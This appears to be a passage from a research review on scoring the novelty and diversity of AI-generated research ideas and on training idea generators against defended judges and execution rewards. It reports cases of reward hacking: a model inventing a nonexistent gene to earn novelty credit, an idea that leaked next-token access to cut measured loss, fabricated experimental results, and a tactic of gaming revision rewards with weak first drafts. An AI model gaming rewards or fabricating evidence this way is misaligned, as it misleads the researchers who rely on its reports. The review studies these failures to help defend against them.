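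Contradiction-based scores handle the second pair better. A language model trained to recognize logical relations classifies pairs of sentences from different outputs. The diversity score rises when one sentence contradicts the other and falls when one implies the other. This suits competing answers to one question better than a list of research ideas, because a proposal about protein folding and a proposal about traffic neither contradict nor imply each other.

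Category entropy is closer to what people usually mean by a range of ideas. Someone sorts the proposals into K types of method, and s₁ to s_K are the shares in each type:

entropy = −(s₁ log s₁ + … + s_K log s_K) / log K

When proposals are sorted into four types, an even split has a normalized entropy of 1, and a split of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent has a normalized entropy of 0.68. Rewording a proposal doesn't change its type, but the score also ignores differences between proposals of the same type. The score also depends on how the proposals are sorted. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* forms its groups by clustering embeddings, so the encoder's errors carry over to the groups.

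*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses categories as its main measure of diversity and embeddings as a check. Among pools of 990 ideas, the one from a language model with default instructions was the least diverse by category and by two embedding measures. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) compares diversity measures with a language model's ratings of sets of short sentences about everyday situations. Measures of content matched the ratings better than measures of wording. One of the best measures agreed with the ratings about which of two sets was more diverse 77.4 percent of the time on one dataset and 67.2 percent on another.

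### How well distance matches expert opinion

Liu and colleagues' *Navigating Ideation Space* is the main test of embedding distance as a measure of novelty in research ideas. They reasoned that a single embedding mixes an idea's problem, method and expected findings, so they trained a separate encoder for each, using citation links between papers. A language model splits an idea into claims. Each claim's score is its distance from the closest match among 259,340 AI papers, and claims that connect many others count for more in the total.

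This score's correlation with average expert ratings was 0.37, against a maximum of about 0.67. On the same 93 ideas, three encoders that embed the text as a whole reached 0.157, 0.287 and 0.333. Splitting the idea up may help, but with so few ideas, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.37 runs from about 0.18 to 0.53, so the score's lead over the best whole-text encoder could easily be due to chance.

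Tests on published papers can be much larger. Xiang, Welke and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Distance*, described biomedical papers by their medical subject terms and calculated the distance between terms from how papers of the previous five years had combined them. They then checked whether the distances could pick out novel papers in two sets of matched pairs:

- 8,902 pairs from F1000Prime, a site where experts recommend papers. One paper in each pair had a tag that suggests novelty, such as "new finding" or "technical advance", and the other did not.
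- 172 pairs of a Nobel Prize-winning paper and another paper from the same year, journal and subfield.

They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen novel paper above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaging the distances between a paper's terms gave AUCs of 0.50 to 0.55 for the expert tags and 0.50 to 0.52 for the Nobel papers, little or no better than guessing.

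Xiang and colleagues did better with the length of the shortest path through all of a paper's terms. For example, four terms along a line with gaps of 1, 3 and 1 have a path length of 5, while four terms that are all 3 apart have a path length of 9, although the average distance between terms is 3 in both cases. Path length reached AUCs of up to 0.61 for the tags and 0.59 for the Nobel papers. Some of this gain may come from the number of terms, since papers with more terms tend to have longer paths.

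Of the five measures of distance between terms, embeddings had the lowest AUC with path length in both tests. These embeddings came from a network of terms rather than from full text, so the result doesn't transfer directly to proposals. In a further test on 142 Nobel pairs, a count of new combinations of phrases reached 0.67, against at most 0.61 for path length. Prizewinning papers often introduce new vocabulary, which a fixed list of subject terms is slow to include. They are important as well as novel, so this test can't separate novelty from importance.

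*Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used tags from the same site, now called H1 Connect. Its novelty score is the share of a paper's pairs of terms that fall in the most distant tenth of all pairs. The 874 papers with a novelty tag averaged 0.138, and matched papers without one averaged 0.135. The difference was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.09. Papers tagged as an interesting hypothesis did score higher, at 0.157 against 0.135. However, the analysis repeated the matching five times and counted each tagged paper every time, so it probably overstates the certainty of that result. A score based only on the distance between language-model embeddings was not significantly higher for any tag.

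### What can mislead a distance score

Some encoders respond mainly to style. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. An encoder trained on meaning gave average pairwise distances of 0.825 for the human essays and 0.824 for the model essays. An encoder trained on style gave 0.348 for the human essays and 0.089 for the model essays. Most encoders respond to both meaning and style, so a defense that restates every idea in neutral prose could lower a diversity score without removing any ideas.

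D'Ambrosio and colleagues found something similar. They trained small models to be ignorant of a topic, such as dental hygiene, to test whether this would make their ideas more original. A stronger model then developed every idea into a proposal. This made the embeddings of different models' proposals more alike, and some differences were no longer significant. A language-model judge still rated the ignorant models' proposals as more novel on most topics.

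Nonsense can also count as distant, so the model that added random text to its answers raised its diversity score. Coherent but impractical ideas can count as distant too. One small model that had never seen text about dental hygiene proposed a mouth-cleaning drone. Its ideas were significantly farther from the baseline model's, but also significantly less feasible.

Scores from different encoders aren't comparable. Before Liu and colleagues trained their encoder for research problems, related pairs of papers had an average distance of 0.06 and unrelated pairs 0.16. After training, the averages were 0.21 and 0.94. On average, related pairs were farther apart after training than unrelated pairs were before it, so a rule such as "anything above 0.2 is novel" makes sense only for a specified encoder.

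The reference collection matters just as much, because adding papers to it can only reduce a proposal's distance to the nearest one. Liu and colleagues attribute the inflated score of the "probabilistic opinion pooling" proposal to a difference in terminology, but their collection held only AI papers from 1993 onward, so it may have lacked much of the classical work.

Even an accurate distance doesn't show whether a difference matters. D'Ambrosio and colleagues made a 7-billion-parameter model forget backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. The embeddings of its ideas on the subject differed significantly from those of the baseline model's ideas, but the judge rated its ideas no more novel, useful or feasible.

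### Which kind of originality each score measures

That comparison with a baseline model, like KL divergence, measures distance from the reference model, which is the third sense of originality. The other scores measure novelty or diversity, but not whether an idea is sound.

| Score | Kind of originality | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest papers | Novelty | Earlier work under another name |
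| Average pairwise distance | Diversity | Many copies of a few ideas |
| Distinct word sequences, token overlap | Diversity of wording | One idea in many wordings |
| Contradiction-based score | Diversity of claims | Ideas on unrelated subjects |
| Entropy over method categories | Diversity of methods | Differences within a category |
| Embedding distance from the original model's outputs | Distance from the reference model | Whether the new ideas are better |
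| KL divergence | Distance from the reference model | Whether the ideas changed at all |

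## What happened to novelty when idea generators were trained against defended judges?

Several teams have trained idea generators against defended judges, but they have rarely compared originality with and without the defense. The most direct comparison is in *Unlocking the next era of therapeutic discovery*, the drug-discovery company Owkin's account of training a model to propose treatments, but it gives no figures for diversity. Kargupta and colleagues measured both originality and diversity, but they added a reward for exploration, not a defense.

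| Study | Main reward | What differed in the comparison | What the team measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owkin | Scores from five judges of drug targets | KL penalty | Variety, without figures |
| Salimi and colleagues | Match with a published paper | Strictness of the judge | The judge's precision and recall |
| Gu and colleagues | Predicted preference of one researcher | Quality penalties, neutral rewriting | A language model's overall preference |
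| Kargupta and colleagues | Novelty, feasibility and relevance | Extra reward for exploration | Originality and diversity |
| Tong and colleagues | Share of wins in a tournament | Accuracy of the judge | Rated impact |

### One drug target for every cancer

Owkin trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to propose a protein to attack in a given cancer, along with the biological reasoning, the patients and the experiments. Five language-model judges, each able to search the web, scored a proposal's novelty, scientific rationale, druggability (whether a drug could act on the protein), clinical feasibility and likely revenue. The system combined these scores into one reward.

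Owkin first trained its model without a KL penalty, and after one pass through the training data the model was proposing the same protein, CXCR4, for every cancer. Developers who use GRPO, the training algorithm in most of these studies, now often leave the penalty out for simplicity and to save computing.

The judges scored each proposal on its own, so they did not penalize the model for repeating itself. A novelty judge that checks whether anyone has tried a protein against one cancer would give the same score even if the model had also named that protein for twenty other cancers. Each proposal could look acceptable even though the collection contained only one target.

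Owkin then restored the KL penalty and reports that this preserved the model's original diversity. This is plausible, but the effect depends on the penalty's weight β, which Owkin does not give. Suppose the untrained model named CXCR4 in 1 percent of its proposals for some cancer. By the earlier formula, CXCR4 proposals would have to earn 6.8 × β more reward than the alternatives for training to raise that share to 90 percent. At β = 0.05 that difference is 0.34, about twice the amount by which training raised Owkin's average reward. At β = 0.001 it is 0.007, which could arise if one judge scored CXCR4 proposals slightly higher.

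Owkin does not say whether the two runs differed only in the penalty, so other changes could also have helped. The collapse came after one epoch and the final run lasted 60 steps, but Owkin does not say how many steps an epoch took. If the final run was shorter, early stopping may explain some of the improvement. Owkin could easily have published a count of distinct targets across a fixed list of cancers for the untrained model and both trained ones.

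The final model's average reward on new questions rose from 0.47 to 0.63, compared with 0.57 for GPT-5 without special training. The model had learned to satisfy the panel, but the gain isn't independent evidence of better or more original ideas because training had optimized this kind of score. Owkin also found that language models scored novelty less consistently than druggability or revenue.

A collapse can be fixed without a KL penalty. Salimi and colleagues ended their generator's collapse onto a blank template by repairing the judge, and left the penalty at zero. Gu and colleagues also used no KL penalty. Neither team reports how varied its final generator's ideas were, so either generator could still have had a milder collapse.

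### Genes that do not exist

Owkin's other defense was a validity gate. In early experiments, the model proposed treating liver cancer with an antibody-drug conjugate (an antibody that carries a toxic drug) aimed at a gene called TREG3R. The biological explanation read well and the proposal scored high on novelty, but TREG3R does not exist. A search for earlier work on an invented gene finds nothing, so a model can easily score high on novelty by making one up.

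The gate looks up each proposed target in standard gene tables and checks that the proposal answers the question. A proposal that fails gets a reward of zero and never reaches the judges.

A gate against invented genes can lower the raw novelty score without making valid proposals any less novel. Suppose 90 of 100 proposals name real genes and average 5 out of 10 for novelty, while the other 10 name invented genes and score 9. The overall average is 5.4. If the gate leads the model to replace the invented genes with real ones of ordinary novelty, the overall average falls by 0.4 to 5.0, but the average for valid proposals stays at 5.0.

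A lookup also has an advantage over a cautious judge, because its result doesn't depend on how familiar an idea is. A gene that appears in two papers passes as easily as one that appears in 20,000. The lookup could still reject a sound target if its tables lack the name used, and it can't catch a false claim about a real gene. Of the defenses in these studies, though, it seems the least likely to remove good unusual ideas. Owkin doesn't report a comparison of results with and without it.

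### Can a good idea earn anything if it differs from the published one?

In the debating panel that Salimi and colleagues built, the evaluator is instructed to accept an idea that captures the published paper's central method, even if secondary parts differ. It must reject an idea that diverges from the paper's fundamental method or contribution. Rejected ideas earn 0, so a good idea can earn 0 because it differs from the paper.

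A variation on the published idea can therefore earn the full reward, while an equally good method based on a different principle would earn nothing. One paper estimated how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, using normalizing flows, which are models that reshape a simple probability distribution into a complicated one. The generator proposed the same technique but left out the paper's theoretical guarantee and its application. One analyst initially wanted to reject the idea, but the other convinced the first that the omissions were secondary, and the evaluator gave the idea a 1.

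A weaker judge might have rewarded that different method by mistake. The single judge's false positives were ideas that experts had labeled as not matching the paper, and these could include good ideas of another kind as well as tricks. Raising precision to 1.00 removes both. The fall in recall doesn't measure the loss of those good ideas, because recall depends only on how many matching ideas a judge misses.

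Missed matches may also reduce originality, depending on which ones the panel misses. If the panel rejects matching ideas at random, the generator should learn the same things more slowly. Training compares ideas in groups of eight, and the model learns nothing from a group in which every idea earns the same reward. If 5 percent of ideas truly matched their papers, the single judge would recognize at least one match in about 18 percent of groups, and the panel in about 11 percent. But if the panel mostly misses the less conventional versions of an idea, training will push the generator toward the most literal ones. Salimi and colleagues do not report which kinds of matches the panel missed.

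The matching reward is less conservative than it sounds, in that the generator couldn't earn it by recalling a paper. The team kept only papers that appeared after the generator's knowledge cutoff. The generator had to arrive at an idea that was new when the paper was written, although only that paper's idea was rewarded.

The team also tested many other judges on the 177 labeled examples.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
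|---|---|---|
| Similarity of embeddings | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Single judge | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Staged comparison of novelty, modeled on peer review | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Three analysts and an evaluator | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Two analysts and an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 |

These judges already vary in strictness, so training one generator against each and comparing their ideas would show whether novelty falls as precision rises. The team did train against earlier judges, but it reports novelty only for generators trained with the final panel.

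The panel's perfect precision is also based on few cases. The reported accuracy and recall imply that about 56 of the 177 examples were true matches and that the panel rewarded about 17 of them. With only 17 examples, the true precision could be as low as 0.84 at 95 percent confidence, about the same as the single judge's measured precision. The team repeated the test five times, but on the same examples, which it had already used to choose among more than fifty versions of the judge. The panel is probably stricter than the single judge, but its advantage in precision is uncertain.

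Training against the panel raised rated novelty compared with the untrained model. A separate language model scored the ideas for novelty on a five-point scale, and the average rose from 3.77 to 4.14 on questions from papers at the ICLR 2024 conference and from 3.42 to 4.06 on questions from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. Experts rating ideas for 30 open research questions gave the untrained model 2.83 for novelty and the trained model 3.43. In the experts' comparison, however, the trained model wrote ten ideas per question and submitted the one it picked as most novel, while the untrained model had no such selection step, so selection may explain some of the experts' preference. The experts rated the trained model slightly lower for feasibility, at 3.13 against 3.29.

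These results show that a generator can become more novel by this measure while training against a very strict judge. They don't show how much the strictness reduced novelty, because that requires a comparison with a generator trained on the single judge.

The training algorithm also mattered. Salimi and colleagues trained one version with PPO instead of GRPO against the same kind of panel. Its average novelty score was 3.56, below the untrained model's 3.77. But when the same evaluator compared ideas in pairs, the PPO version scored slightly higher on novelty than the untrained model, 1.59 against 1.00 on a scale from 1 to 5.

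### Penalties for weak ideas

Gu and colleagues built a defense that itself rewards novelty. They collected ratings of 2,000 ideas from each of five "researchers", two PhD students and three language models. For each researcher, they trained a reward model to predict the ratings, then trained a generator with 8 billion parameters on this reward:

reward = predicted preference − quality penalties − format and length penalties

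A separate language model, the quality judge, scores each idea from 0 to 4 on faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. Each score s carries a penalty of (4 − s)/4, which ranges from 0 for a top score to 1 for a score of 0. Under the judge's instructions, renaming or rephrasing earlier work does not count as a contribution.

Novelty and feasibility have equal weight in this sum, so a bold idea with 4 for novelty and 2 for feasibility loses 0.5, as does a safe idea with those two scores reversed. An unfamiliar idea can still get a lower total than a familiar one if the judge marks it down on several counts. If it scores one point lower for each of feasibility, significance and coherence, it loses 0.75, and a two-point lead in novelty recovers only 0.5. Under its instructions, the judge should lower several scores only when each reduction has its own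 justification, but the team leaves the judge's reliability for further study.

The novelty score measures an idea only against the literature review supplied with the request. An idea that repeats a paper missing from that review can get full marks, so the penalty discourages copying from the supplied papers more than copying in general.

To test the parts of the system, the team trained one version without the quality judge, one without neutral rewriting and one without the reward model. GPT-5.6 Terra, a language model, chose between each version and the full system on 76 research requests. Terra had also acted as the researcher whose ratings trained the reward model in this experiment.

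| Alternative to the full system | Times Terra preferred the full system |
|---|---|
| Version without the quality judge | 69 of 76 |
| Version without the reward model | 51 of 76 |
| Version without neutral rewriting | 45 of 76 |
| Untrained model | 60 of 76 |

Using Terra as the judge makes sense because the generator was trained on an imitation of Terra's ratings. Comparing the two tests whether the generator exploited flaws in the imitation. Terra's ratings serve as the gold reward, but they can't show whether Terra is itself a good judge of ideas.

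By that test, the quality judge prevented a good deal of hacking. Terra rejected the version trained without that judge more often than it rejected the untrained model. Training without the quality judge may have made the ideas worse than no training, even with neutral rewriting and length limits. The two sets of comparisons can't prove this, because Terra might not have ranked the ideas consistently and the team reports no direct comparison between that version and the untrained model.

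The evidence for neutral rewriting is weaker. If Terra had no preference, it would still choose one side or the other at least 45 times out of 76 in about one experiment in eight.

None of these comparisons measures originality. Two of the seven scores in Terra's original ratings were for novelty, so its overall preference may partly reflect novelty. But in the ablation Terra only chose the idea it preferred, and the team reports no separate novelty or diversity scores for the trained generators. The quality judge was already scoring novelty during training, so it would have helped to publish the average novelty score with and without the other four penalties, though that score is not an independent measure.

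In the paper's one before-and-after example, the prompt requested ideas about creating practice environments for AI agents that use software tools. The untrained model proposed a system that generates changing environments with several agents. A trained version proposed comparing two existing kinds of environment, one with explicit rules for how its state changes and one without. The second idea is easier to test, and the reward model scored it 4.64, up from 3.27 for the first. If the penalties turned most proposals into controlled comparisons of existing methods, each could be sound and somewhat new while the range of research types narrowed. A single example can't show whether this happened, and the generator's instructions may also have encouraged comparisons, since they called for a key comparison whenever an idea made a causal claim.

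### A reward for exploring is not a defense

Kargupta and colleagues come closest to measuring the novelty lost to defenses, because they report originality and diversity for the same generators under two rewards. Their agent writes a research proposal in up to five steps. It can search the literature, simulate a debate with other experts, challenge an accepted assumption, write, or stop. For the first three actions, it also chooses how conventional or adventurous to be.

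The basic reward depends only on the finished proposal's novelty, feasibility and relevance. The added process reward scores each intermediate step on exploration (how far it departs from earlier steps) and contribution (how much it helped the final proposal).

| Generator | Originality win rate (95% interval) | Effective number of research types, out of 7 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, writing in one pass | 2.5% (1.4 to 4.5) | 5.2 (4.8 to 5.5) |
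| Trained on the finished proposal | 56.3% (51.6 to 60.9) | 6.6 (6.3 to 6.7) |
| Trained on the proposal and the steps | 61.6% (57.0 to 66.1) | 6.0 (5.6 to 6.2) |

The process reward isn't a defense, since it neither checks whether the generator is exploiting the judge nor limits how far the generator can drift. It penalizes attempts that stop early, and the contribution score marks down repeated steps, but both penalties encourage exploration. The experiment therefore shows what happened when the team rewarded more exploration, and its result doesn't measure how preventing reward hacking affects novelty.

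The fall in diversity is also better supported than the rise in originality. The diversity intervals don't overlap, but the two originality intervals do, and chance could produce a 5.3-point difference in originality with this many test proposals. All of these intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of test proposals, so another training run could give a different result.

The agent's behavior suggests why more exploration led to less variety. The process reward compares a step only with earlier steps in the same attempt, so the agent can repeat the same adventurous routine in every attempt. Kargupta and colleagues found that the agent trained with this reward challenged accepted assumptions more often. If most proposals start by overturning an assumption, each can seem original even though the collection contains fewer types of idea.

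Some of the extra originality may not have been valid. When asked to turn video lectures into interactive presentations, the agent with the process reward proposed virtual teachers that make deliberate mistakes for students to find. The team considered this the most novel of the proposals it examined on that topic, but the proposal also included improvements in learning from an experiment that nobody had run. A judge of originality might have been reacting to the idea, the invented evidence or both.

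The effect of the process reward depended heavily on the agent. Adding it to a version without the levels of adventurousness cut the originality win rate from 46.6 to 6.5 percent, the same as before training.

Part of the study's reward works like a defense, but the team did not test it separately. The reward averages the novelty of a proposal's parts but uses the lowest feasibility score among them. This resembles the worst-case rule for ensembles, applied to the parts of one proposal. For example, a proposal with three phases that each score 3 for novelty and 4 for both feasibility and relevance gets a reward of 3.67, the average of 3, 4 and 4. If a bolder version of one phase scores 5 for novelty but 2 for feasibility, the proposal's average novelty rises to 3.67, but its feasibility falls to 2 and its reward falls to 3.22. With average feasibility, the reward would have stayed at 3.67.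 Training the same agent under both rules would measure the effect of a real defense using the team's existing tools.

Both trained agents produced a wider range of research types than the untrained model, even with a KL weight of only 0.001. Some of that difference could come from searching and debating rather than from training, because the untrained model wrote its proposals in one pass without either step. The diversity scores also compare proposals on different topics, so they don't measure how varied several proposals on one topic would be.

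The team also tried to protect variety by replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one about half the time early in training, then gradually reducing the rate. According to the paper's text, removing these swaps lowered the effective number of research types by about 0.7, which is the difference from the agent trained only on finished proposals. But the results table lists the version without swaps under the agent trained with the process reward, and the drop from that agent is less than 0.1. The swaps could therefore have been important or almost irrelevant, depending on which reward the comparison used.

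### Better judges and separate critics

A more accurate judge should leave the generator less to exploit without making it more cautious. Tong and colleagues tested this by training the same generator against the 4-billion-parameter version of their citation-trained judge and against the same model without citation training. On a test set of paired papers, the trained judge was right 77.3 percent of the time and the untrained one 58.1 percent.

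Training with the better judge produced a better generator by the team's measure. Three other language models voted on whether an idea from each trained generator had more potential impact than one from the same generator before training. The larger generator won 81.5 percent of these comparisons after training with the better judge and 73.0 percent with the weaker one. For seed papers published after the training period, it won 83.0 and 70.5 percent, respectively.

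A judge trained on citations estimates potential impact rather than novelty, and it may favor topics that many people already work on. In one example from the paper, the judge correctly picked a paper on a training algorithm over one on generating training data, partly on the grounds that optimization methods have more lasting and general relevance. That is a sensible reason to expect more citations, but it doesn't show which paper is more original. Tong and colleagues leave recognizing distinctive and diverse ideas to future work.

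The tournament that supplies their reward also hides signs of hacking. Each comparison has one winner, so the average share of wins within a group is always one half, even if the generator learns a trick. Salimi and colleagues had a sudden rise in reward to investigate, but the average reward in a tournament can't show such a rise. To detect hacking, a developer who uses a tournament has to compare the generator with an earlier version of itself or with a fixed set of ideas.

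Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defended their judge in *DeepInnovator* by separating criticism from scoring. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model a summary of a real paper's references and had it write an idea and revise it several times. One language model suggested improvements, and another, which could see the real paper's idea, scored the drafts. The generator never saw the scorer's comments, which should make it harder for the generator to learn which phrasing scores well. The scorer also had to list its reasons before scoring, and Fan and colleagues penalized ideas shorter than 3,000 or longer than 5,000 characters because length had influenced the scores.

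The trained model won between 80.5 and 93.8 percent of comparisons with untrained baselines. The training method as a whole worked by the team's measures, but these comparisons don't separate the effect of the defenses from that of the training. As in *Debate as Reward*, the reward also uses an existing paper as its target, but it gives partial credit for improvement instead of requiring a match.

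Gu and colleagues describe *EvoIdeator* (2026) as training an idea generator on feedback grounded in a checklist. A checklist gives a judge less freedom to reward style, but the judge also can't reward a strength that isn't on the list. The checklist's effect on originality therefore depends on its items, and measuring that effect would require training the same generator with and without the checklist.

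The generator in *DeepInnovator* can raise its reward by writing a worse first draft, without making the final idea any better or more original. Separate critics don't remove this weakness. Each revision's reward is the new draft's score minus the previous draft's, so if the scorer is consistent, the total is the last draft's score minus the first's. A generator that starts with a 7 and ends with an 8 gets 1 point, while one that starts with a 3 and ends with the same 8 gets 5.

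## Does rewarding real experimental results remove the trade-off?

Rewarding measured experimental results removes one source of the trade-off, because the reward no longer depends on how familiar or persuasive an idea sounds. But it can introduce another source, a preference for ideas that are easy to implement. In the main experiment on research ideas, training on measured results raised the average result but not the best one, and by the end over 90% of proposals were versions of the same two ideas.

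### What running the experiment can catch

An execution reward comes from carrying out an idea and measuring what happens. The generators in the previous section could impress a judge with confident wording or made-up results, but neither affects the measurement.

A generator can still exploit flaws in how the result is measured. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns written ideas into code and runs them. Several times during development, an idea changed a language model's attention mechanism so that the model could see the words it was supposed to predict. This lowers the measured error without improving the model. The team then froze the evaluation settings and made the model predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time in the final test. Such a flaw is easier to fix than flaws in a judge's taste, because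 a programmer can check whether the model has access to the next token.

### Two research problems with automatic scores

Si and colleagues gave their idea generator two problems. The first was to improve on GRPO for training a small model to solve math problems, with the trained model's accuracy as the reward. The second was to improve the pretraining of a language model with 124 million parameters, with the reward being 1 divided by the model's validation loss (a measure of its prediction error) after 25 minutes of training.

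For each idea, a coding model wrote ten candidate changes to the existing program, and the system ran the first one that fit. An idea whose experiment failed earned a reward of 0. The team used these rewards to train Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, to propose better ideas.

| | Math training | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the unmodified program | 0.480 | 0.307 |
| Ideas per epoch | 256 | 128 |
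| Average reward at the start | 0.253 | 0.194 |
| Average reward at the end | 0.343 (after 40 epochs) | 0.246 (after 68 epochs) |
| Best reward in each epoch | No clear rise | No clear rise |

*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the paper's two lead authors, gives the same figures. It describes the same line of research, so it is not an independent replication.

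### Why an easy idea can earn more than a good one

The average rewards are below those of the unmodified programs because failed experiments count as 0. The average can therefore rise when more ideas run, even if no idea gets better. If every math idea that ran only matched the unmodified program's 0.480, increasing the share that ran from 53 to 71 percent would raise the average from 0.253 to 0.343. In pretraining, an increase from 63 to 80 percent would also raise the average without better ideas.

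The pretraining reward strongly favors reliability. In a separate search with a stronger model, the best idea cut the loss from 3.255 to 3.141, which raises the reward by only 0.011. Getting an ordinary idea to run at all adds 0.307, about 27 times as much. If a harmless tweak always ran and the best idea failed 4 percent of the time, the tweak would get a higher average reward. Failures matter less under the math reward. The best math idea from the searches reached 69.4 percent accuracy, and it could fail about 30 percent of the time and still match the average reward of a tweak that always ran.

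One possible fix is to reward only improvement over the unmodified program, so that a harmless tweak gets no reward. This would weaken the generator's incentive to avoid difficult ideas, but most of its ideas might get a reward of 0 and provide nothing to learn from.

The generator's behavior fits this explanation. Its reasoning before each idea became much shorter during training, while the ideas stayed about the same length. In the first 20 epochs, ideas that followed the longest reasoning ran less often than those that followed the shortest. Si and colleagues suggest that long reasoning tends to produce complicated ideas, so training discouraged it.

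Whether an idea runs also depends on which model implements it. On the math problem, 84 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas ran when it implemented them itself, but only 42 percent ran when GPT-5 implemented them. A generator rewarded on the results of GPT-5's implementations would therefore learn to avoid some ideas that another model could have implemented. An execution check rejects more of the ideas that are hard to build, which Owkin's lookup of gene names does not. Better coding models should reduce this bias.

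In pretraining, the range of ideas narrowed. Before training, 51 of the 128 proposals in a batch either swapped one standard normalization method for another or averaged the model's parameters over time. By epoch 68, these two ideas accounted for 119 of the 128 proposals.

This collapse can happen without any reward hacking. Both ideas are legitimate experiments, and the generator was rewarded because its proposals usually worked.

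### Varied wording, similar methods

Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the math problem. They showed the generator earlier ideas and their results, which produced no clear gain. They rewarded longer outputs, which kept the reasoning from getting shorter, but the total reward stopped rising. They also penalized token overlap (Jaccard similarity) with the previous epoch's ideas.

With the overlap penalty, similarity between epochs stayed roughly constant and the measured results generally improved, but not noticeably faster than without it. The team stopped these runs early. They had counted the two repeated ideas in pretraining, not in the math problem, so the trial doesn't show whether the penalty would have prevented that collapse. A generator could also avoid the penalty by describing the same method in new words.

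Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, found that wording can stay varied while methods converge. They trained an idea generator on the histories of software projects, which record both successful and unsuccessful changes. They then trained a verifier on those outcomes to predict whether a proposed change would help, and used its predictions as the reward. Because this reward only predicts an experiment's result, computing it takes fewer resources than running the experiment, but it is easier to exploit.

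During training, measures of wording changed by only 2 to 8 percent, while measures of how widely the ideas were spread across families of methods worsened by 18 to 29 percent. An established remedy that rewards less predictable wording did not help. On a benchmark built from records of improvements to the pretraining program that Si and colleagues adapted, the most common family made up 41.5 percent of ideas before reinforcement learning, 62.1 percent after ordinary training, and 64.3 percent after training with the remedy.

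A more accurate verifier made the concentration worse. Zou and colleagues compared three verifiers that correctly ranked 55, 67 and 83 percent of pairs of changes. After training, the most common family made up 49.1, 58.8 and 62.5 percent of ideas, respectively. This may be because a weak verifier's mistakes spread rewards over many methods, while an accurate one keeps rewarding whichever family does best. Better accuracy should reduce hacking, so this is evidence that less hacking can come with less variety. But the team measured neither hacking nor distance from existing work in this comparison.

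Their own remedy works on methods instead of words. It sorts ideas into categories and adjusts the rewards:

adjusted reward = reward − β × s × φ

Here s is the standard deviation of rewards in the current group of ideas, φ is how far the category's usual reward is above or below that of other categories, and β sets the strength of the correction. If s is 0.1, φ is 2 and β is 0.5, the reward for an idea from a favored category drops by 0.1. The best idea in each category keeps its full reward, so the correction mainly lowers the rewards of weaker variants of a popular method.

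With this correction, the most common family's share on the benchmark fell to 33.5 percent. The team also tested ideas on a commercial recommendation system, where the generator's first choice improved results for 69 percent of prompts with the correction and 68 percent without it. At least one of its top three choices improved results for 83 percent of prompts with the correction and 79 percent without it. These small gains suggest that variety can increase without making the results worse, and that it is most useful when a developer can try several ideas.

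### Training for the best result instead of the average

In research, the best result usually matters more than the average, because a team can discard the failures and keep what works. Suppose one math idea always runs and reaches 50 percent accuracy, while another runs only one time in ten but then reaches 69 percent. The safe idea has an average reward of 0.50 and the risky one 0.069. But in 256 attempts, the risky idea is almost certain to run at least once, which makes the best result 69 percent.

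Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, changed the training objective to reflect this. In place of the average reward R, their method maximizes

log( average of exp(βR) )

With a small β, this behaves like the ordinary average. As β grows, the highest rewards dominate. In the example, the risky idea becomes the better choice once β exceeds about 12. A very large β makes training unstable early on, so the method adjusts β during training. The method also includes a KL penalty, whose weight is separate from β.

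One method trains a separate copy of an open language model on each problem, using each solution's score as the reward. In one GPU programming contest, the fastest program it produced took 1,161 microseconds on one type of chip. The best human entry took 1,371, and the best of 25,600 samples from the untrained model took 5,390. Training on measured results can therefore improve the best result as well as the average. The new training objective may not explain all of the improvement, because the method also starts many attempts from good earlier solutions.

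For a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, the method also found a construction structurally different from earlier ones. It is asymmetric with 600 pieces, and it beat the previous record, a symmetric construction with 95. This is more concrete evidence of originality than a judge's rating, but it is only one example. The model was also writing programs for a precisely defined problem, which leaves much less room for variety than proposing a research direction.

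*CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a curiosity bonus to this method. A small network predicts how the language model's internal state will change as the model writes, and the bonus is larger where the prediction is worse. This is the reverse of the caution penalty that Yu, Wu and Block use. With the bonus, the average best result over three runs improved on five of six math problems and matched the best known result on the sixth.

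The bonus also made the programs more varied. In the last stage of training on the Erdős problem, a score for structural differences in the code was 411 with the bonus and 331 without it. Feng and colleagues caution that different code does not necessarily express a different idea.

Ordinary score-based rewards don't always cause collapse either. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) reports that its generator kept proposing varied hypotheses after training on experimental scores. The paper attributes this to verbalized sampling, in which the model writes several hypotheses together and can make each one different.

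### Requiring every proposal to be surprising

A system can converge on a few methods even when nobody trains the idea generator. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, teams of five AI agents proposed ways to train language models out of bad behavior such as sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The agents tested each proposal, saw the score and tried again, but their own parameters never changed. Of their proposals for reducing sycophancy, 98 percent relied on training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95 percent relied on training with pairs of better and worse responses.

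Across ten such problems, the spread of proposals over known families of methods averaged about half its maximum and declined slightly. The best score reached about 80 percent of its final value within the first quarter of a run. Teams that explored more widely did not get better scores.

Starting with more varied ideas increased the variety of methods only briefly. For one problem, the researchers gave each of the five agents a different human idea. At first, the spread of methods was equivalent to 3.7 equally common families, compared with 2.8 when all five agents started from the same idea. The advantage disappeared within about 20 proposals. In the second half of the runs, teams with different ideas, one shared idea or no human idea were all down to about 1.3 families. Each figure is an average over seven runs.

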